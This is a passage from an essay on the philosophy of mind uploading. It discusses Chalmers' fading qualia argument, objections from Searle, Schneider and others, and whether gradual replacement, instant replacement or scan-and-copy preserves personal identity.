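Chalmers (1995) defends that assumption in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Suppose a silicon brain with exactly the same organisation as a human one has no qualia. If surgeons changed the human brain into the silicon one neuron by neuron, the qualia would have to disappear somewhere along the way.

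The person's conscious experiences might vanish all at once. But then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would switch off a rich field of experience, and Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a discontinuity. The experiences might instead fade gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is watching a basketball game when half his neurons have been replaced. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is deafening and his head is throbbing. In fact he sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He can't notice the difference, because every part of his brain sends the same signals as before.

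If Joe's experience faded, he would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds that very hard to believe, so he concludes that Joe's experience doesn't fade and that the silicon brain at the end is conscious too. He doesn't consider this a sorites argument, since he allows that experience could fade by degrees and rejects the idea only because of what it would imply about Joe.

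Searle described a more frightening possibility in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. As the silicon spreads, the patient's experience shrinks while outward behaviour stays normal. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to shout "I'm going totally blind" but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Searle did not rule out silicon as a basis for consciousness, but in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* he said that any conscious system must have the relevant causal powers of the brain. A chip could imitate a neuron's signals without having those powers.

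Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be having the horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle doesn't believe the silicon is having those thoughts. This is a good reply to the story of the trapped patient, but Searle could drop the horror and say that the patient goes blind without forming any belief about it. That patient would be in Joe's position, so the dispute would again be about whether a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience.

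Some philosophers think a person could lose conscious experience during a gradual upload without noticing. They point to people with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these people's reasoning is damaged, while Joe, his imagined person whose neurons are partly replaced by silicon chips, reasons as well as anyone. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Ned Block, who suspects that consciousness depends on biology, finds this reply circular. Chalmers counts Joe's mind as healthy because it sends the right signals, but if experience depends on more than signals, Joe's ability to look inward has failed badly.

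In a companion argument, Chalmers imagines a switch that moves part of a brain's work back and forth between neurons and an equivalent chip. If the chip produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch would make colours "dance" before the patient's eyes without the patient noticing. Chalmers considers this absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the change leaves what passes from the back of the brain to the front exactly the same.

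Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, also question the choice between sudden and gradual loss, warning against assuming that only abrupt causes have abrupt effects. A ruler pressed at both ends with slowly increasing force, for example, stays almost straight and then buckles. Chalmers had anticipated such examples and replied that the underlying quantities still pass through intermediate values. The ruler bends through every angle in between, so experience should pass through faded states too, however briefly.

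Mogensen avoids both sudden and fading loss of experience. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it is vague how much of a system has to be neural tissue for it to count as a brain. On this view, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, so he doesn't have a dim experience and isn't definitely mistaken about anything. Mogensen's answer is ingenious, but it is hard to accept that there could be no fact about whether someone has a throbbing headache.

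Chalmers' argument also has strange implications. Instead of using silicon, surgeons could replace each neuron with a tiny person who passes on the right signals. These people could then take over one another's jobs until only one remained, keeping written records of what every neuron should be doing. The result would resemble Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers accepts that this system would be conscious, although the person inside would not have its experiences. Searle would see this as a reason to reject the argument.

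No operation could settle whether a person survives gradual uploading. Moravec's patient presses a button to check that nothing changes, but a circuit that sends the right signals will make the patient report that nothing has changed, whether or not that is true. Chalmers agrees that we already know what such a patient would say. He expects that seeing friends and relatives live normally with partly silicon brains will convince most people that the person survives. It probably would convince them, but those friends and relatives would behave the same way if he were wrong.

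### How much change a person can survive

Even if consciousness continues, it may come to belong to someone else. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you". She mainly discusses brain enhancement, where each addition to someone's memory or intelligence might be harmless, but all of them together might replace that person with a different one.

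This objection is stronger against Kurzweil's merger than against Chalmers' argument. In Chalmers' argument, Dave's memories and character stay the same and only the material changes, whereas Kurzweil wants people to add artificial thinking capacity until it greatly exceeds the biological part. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of the mind if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. His view is plausible for modest changes, as when a child grows up. But a chain of small changes could also turn Dave into an exact psychological copy of Napoleon, and few people would say that Dave had survived.

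Kurzweil defends the merger of people and machines by appealing to gradual replacement. He notes that the body constantly replaces its molecules, and compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream", which persists while the water flows through it. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he imagines someone who has one part of the brain replaced, likes the result, and has more parts replaced until none of the original brain is left. There are never two people at any point, and he concludes that the patient still exists. If so, people who merge with machines gradually need not fear that they are dying.

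In his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), Kurzweil considered a copy of himself, Ray 2. He argued that Ray 2 can't be Ray, because Ray might not even know that the copy existed. If someone copied Ray and then destroyed the original, it would be "the end of me". The difficulty he saw is that gradual replacement would produce a being just like Ray 2. In another version of the essay, *Who am I + What am I*, he notes that the gradual method never leaves an old and a new self alive together. The two methods do differ in this way, but it's not obvious why that should decide whether Ray lives.

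Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presented Kurzweil's and Schneider's views together. In it, Kurzweil said that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". This may be true of the species, but it doesn't establish how much expansion an individual would survive.

### From a hundred months to an instant

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both promote research on uploading, build on Kurzweil's difficulty in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), arguing that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. To make the comparison fair, they assume that the scanning team builds a physical brain of artificial neurons, atom-for-atom identical to the one gradual replacement would have produced.

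They connect gradual replacement and scan-and-copy through an imaginary third method. Artificial neurons enter the brain, learn to imitate the real ones, and all take over when someone flips a switch. This resembles gradual replacement because it happens inside the skull, and scan-and-copy because everything changes at once. Chalmers' slow procedure becomes this third method if we speed it up. The table assumes a brain of 86 billion neurons.

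| Time to replace the whole brain | Neurons replaced per second | Replaced in a tenth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 330 | 33 |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One day | 1 million | 100,000 |
| One hour | 24 million | 2.4 million |
| One minute | 1.4 billion | 140 million |
| One second | 86 billion | 8.6 billion |
| An instant | All at once | 86 billion |

Someone who thinks Dave survives in the first row and dies in the last has to say where the change happens. If there is an exact limit, he might survive a 61-minute operation but die in a 60-minute one, even though both produce identical brains. If survival instead declines gradually as the operation gets faster, the same brain might be 70 percent Dave after one procedure and 30 percent Dave after another. Wiley and Koene ask what it could mean to create 30 percent of a new person. They consider it simpler to conclude that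 speed makes no difference.

Wiley and Koene make a similar argument about distance. An artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the real one, so the neuron's function always moves, typically by 10 to 100 microns. Over 86 billion neurons, that adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres, and they ask why a few more metres across an operating room should matter. The total is misleading, because if a thousand people each take a one-metre step, nobody has walked a kilometre. Their better argument is simply that it would be odd if a person could survive a move of 50 microns but not one of five metres.

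Chalmers had already imagined speeding up the process, and he sees no difference in principle between taking years and taking hours, or between minutes and seconds. But he admits that his argument from the stream of consciousness gets weaker when large parts of the brain change from one moment to the next. In the table, that starts somewhere between a minute and a second. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, addresses the claim that scan-and-copy interrupts the stream of consciousness. People seem to survive dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia, so an interruption can't be fatal in itself.

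The philosopher Clas Weber thinks the speed of uploading can matter to whether a person survives it, and in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* he points out that we already judge ordinary objects this way. If mechanics replace a few parts of a car each year, the owner still has the same car, but if they throw out every part at once and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car, even if the result is identical. A person's survival may likewise depend on how the upload was made as well as on the result.

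Weber's explanation is that a lasting object has to cause its own later states from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. After a small repair, mostly old parts determine what the object does next, and the new part gradually becomes one of them, whereas after total replacement only new parts determine what happens next. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. Once the process is under way, replacing one part per unit of time keeps 97 percent of the parts old, replacing five keeps 85 percent old, and replacing ten keeps 70 percent old.

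The same model gives an answer for the brain. If an artificial neuron takes a time a to become an established part, and the whole replacement takes a longer time T, the share of established parts is

1 − a/T

Suppose a is one minute. The share then never falls below 98 percent in an operation lasting an hour, but it falls to 50 percent in one lasting two minutes and to zero in one lasting a minute or less. If a person needs a share of at least 90 percent to survive, the fastest safe operation takes ten minutes.

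Nobody knows either number, and it isn't clear that *a* measures anything real. An artificial neuron sends the same signals in its first second as in its second minute, so it's unclear why it would count as part of Dave's brain only later. Weber could drop this part of the theory and still distinguish gradual replacement from instant replacement, in which no old part remains to absorb the new ones. But then even a one-second operation might be safe if it proceeded in small enough steps.

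Weber accepts that his view implies either a sharp limit or a range of unclear cases, but argues that we have to accept this for cars and trees anyway. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. The comparison with cars has a weakness, though, because someone about to enter an operating room wants to know whether they will wake up, while deciding whether a rebuilt car is the same car may only be deciding how to use a word.

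### When the original is still alive

Chalmers imagines a non-destructive scan that creates an upload of Dave and leaves his body unharmed. He calls the man in the old body BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. If it could not, destructive scan-and-copy would kill Dave and leave a copy in his place.

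In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider discusses, a man with an inoperable brain condition pays for a scan and expects to wake up in an android body. Instead, he opens his eyes in the scanner, still ill. The android gets his legal identity, and he goes to live out his life on the Moon. Schneider concludes that having the right mental pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person. She suggests also requiring a continuous path through space and time, which the man has but the android lacks.

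She says this would rule out every kind of uploading. It would certainly rule out scan-and-copy, but it's less clear why it should rule out gradual replacement inside the skull, because a brain that changes its parts slowly can follow as continuous a path as a body that changes its molecules.

A believer in scan-and-copy can reply that a person survives as whoever most closely continues them. BioDave is the closest while he lives, and DigiDave becomes the closest if BioDave dies. On this theory, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to a different body in another room, which many philosophers find unacceptable. The theory also fails if two candidates are equally close. Moravec's patient could copy the finished program into two identical machines, so gradual uploading doesn't avoid the problem of duplicates for long.

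In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a case in which surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a new body, and both halves work well. The two people who wake up can't both be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other. Yet if only one half had been transplanted successfully, we would have said that the patient survived, and it would be strange if a second success meant that the patient died.

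Parfit concluded that we should care about what he called relation R, roughly the continuation of someone's memories, intentions and character, rather than about identity. A person can have this relation to two later people at once. He thought the question "Will it still be me?" was empty in some intermediate cases, because once we know what will happen to the brain and the mind, there is nothing further to discover.

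On this view, Dave has what matters in both BioDave and DigiDave. Wiley and Koene prefer to say that his identity branches and both are equally his descendants. Wiley writes on the website of Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, that the upload will be convinced the procedure worked, while the person in the old body will be just as sure it failed. People usually side with the person in the old body. Wiley and Koene regard this as a prejudice, but BioDave has a good reason to care, because DigiDave's existence won't be much comfort to him if someone now offers to kill him painlessly.

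### Which theories make speed matter

The answer depends on what counts as a person surviving. The table covers the case where the artificial brain is conscious and scan-and-copy destroys the original body.

| What survival requires | Slow replacement | Instant replacement | Scan-and-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same biological brain | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| The same living organism | Survives if the body lives | Survives if the body lives | Dies |
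| The same brain, though its parts may change | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| An unbroken stream of consciousness | Survives | Unclear | Dies |
| The same mental pattern, however it is produced | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Being the closest continuer | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Speed itself matters only in the third and fourth rows. Weber thinks something like the third row's view is standard among philosophers. In the second row, location matters more than speed. An artificial brain inside a living body might keep the organism alive, while Moravec's patient would die when the old body did. For Parfit, all three procedures could preserve what matters. Schneider also mentions the view that there is no self, in which case no one survives or dies.

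Philosophers disagree about which of these is right. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those who answered, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Among supporters of psychological theories of identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who favoured biological theories. The question did not involve silicon, so fewer might have chosen survival if asked about uploading.

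If both methods work equally well, gradual replacement is the safer choice. In three rows of the table, a person survives slow replacement but dies in scan-and-copy, and in no row is the reverse true. Preferring the gradual method is therefore reasonable even if Wiley and Koene are probably right that there is no difference. Chalmers would happily choose it but would hesitate before a destructive scan. In practice, though, billions of devices might damage a living brain in ways that a scanner working on a preserved one would not.

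A dying person may not be able to choose gradual uploading, since only scan-and-copy is even partly within reach. Refusing it would then mean certain death, so even a small chance of survival could make it worth trying. Chalmers also suggests preserving the brain at low temperature in case doctors can one day revive it and perhaps replace it gradually. Nobody knows whether today's methods preserve enough of the brain for scan-and-copy or revival.
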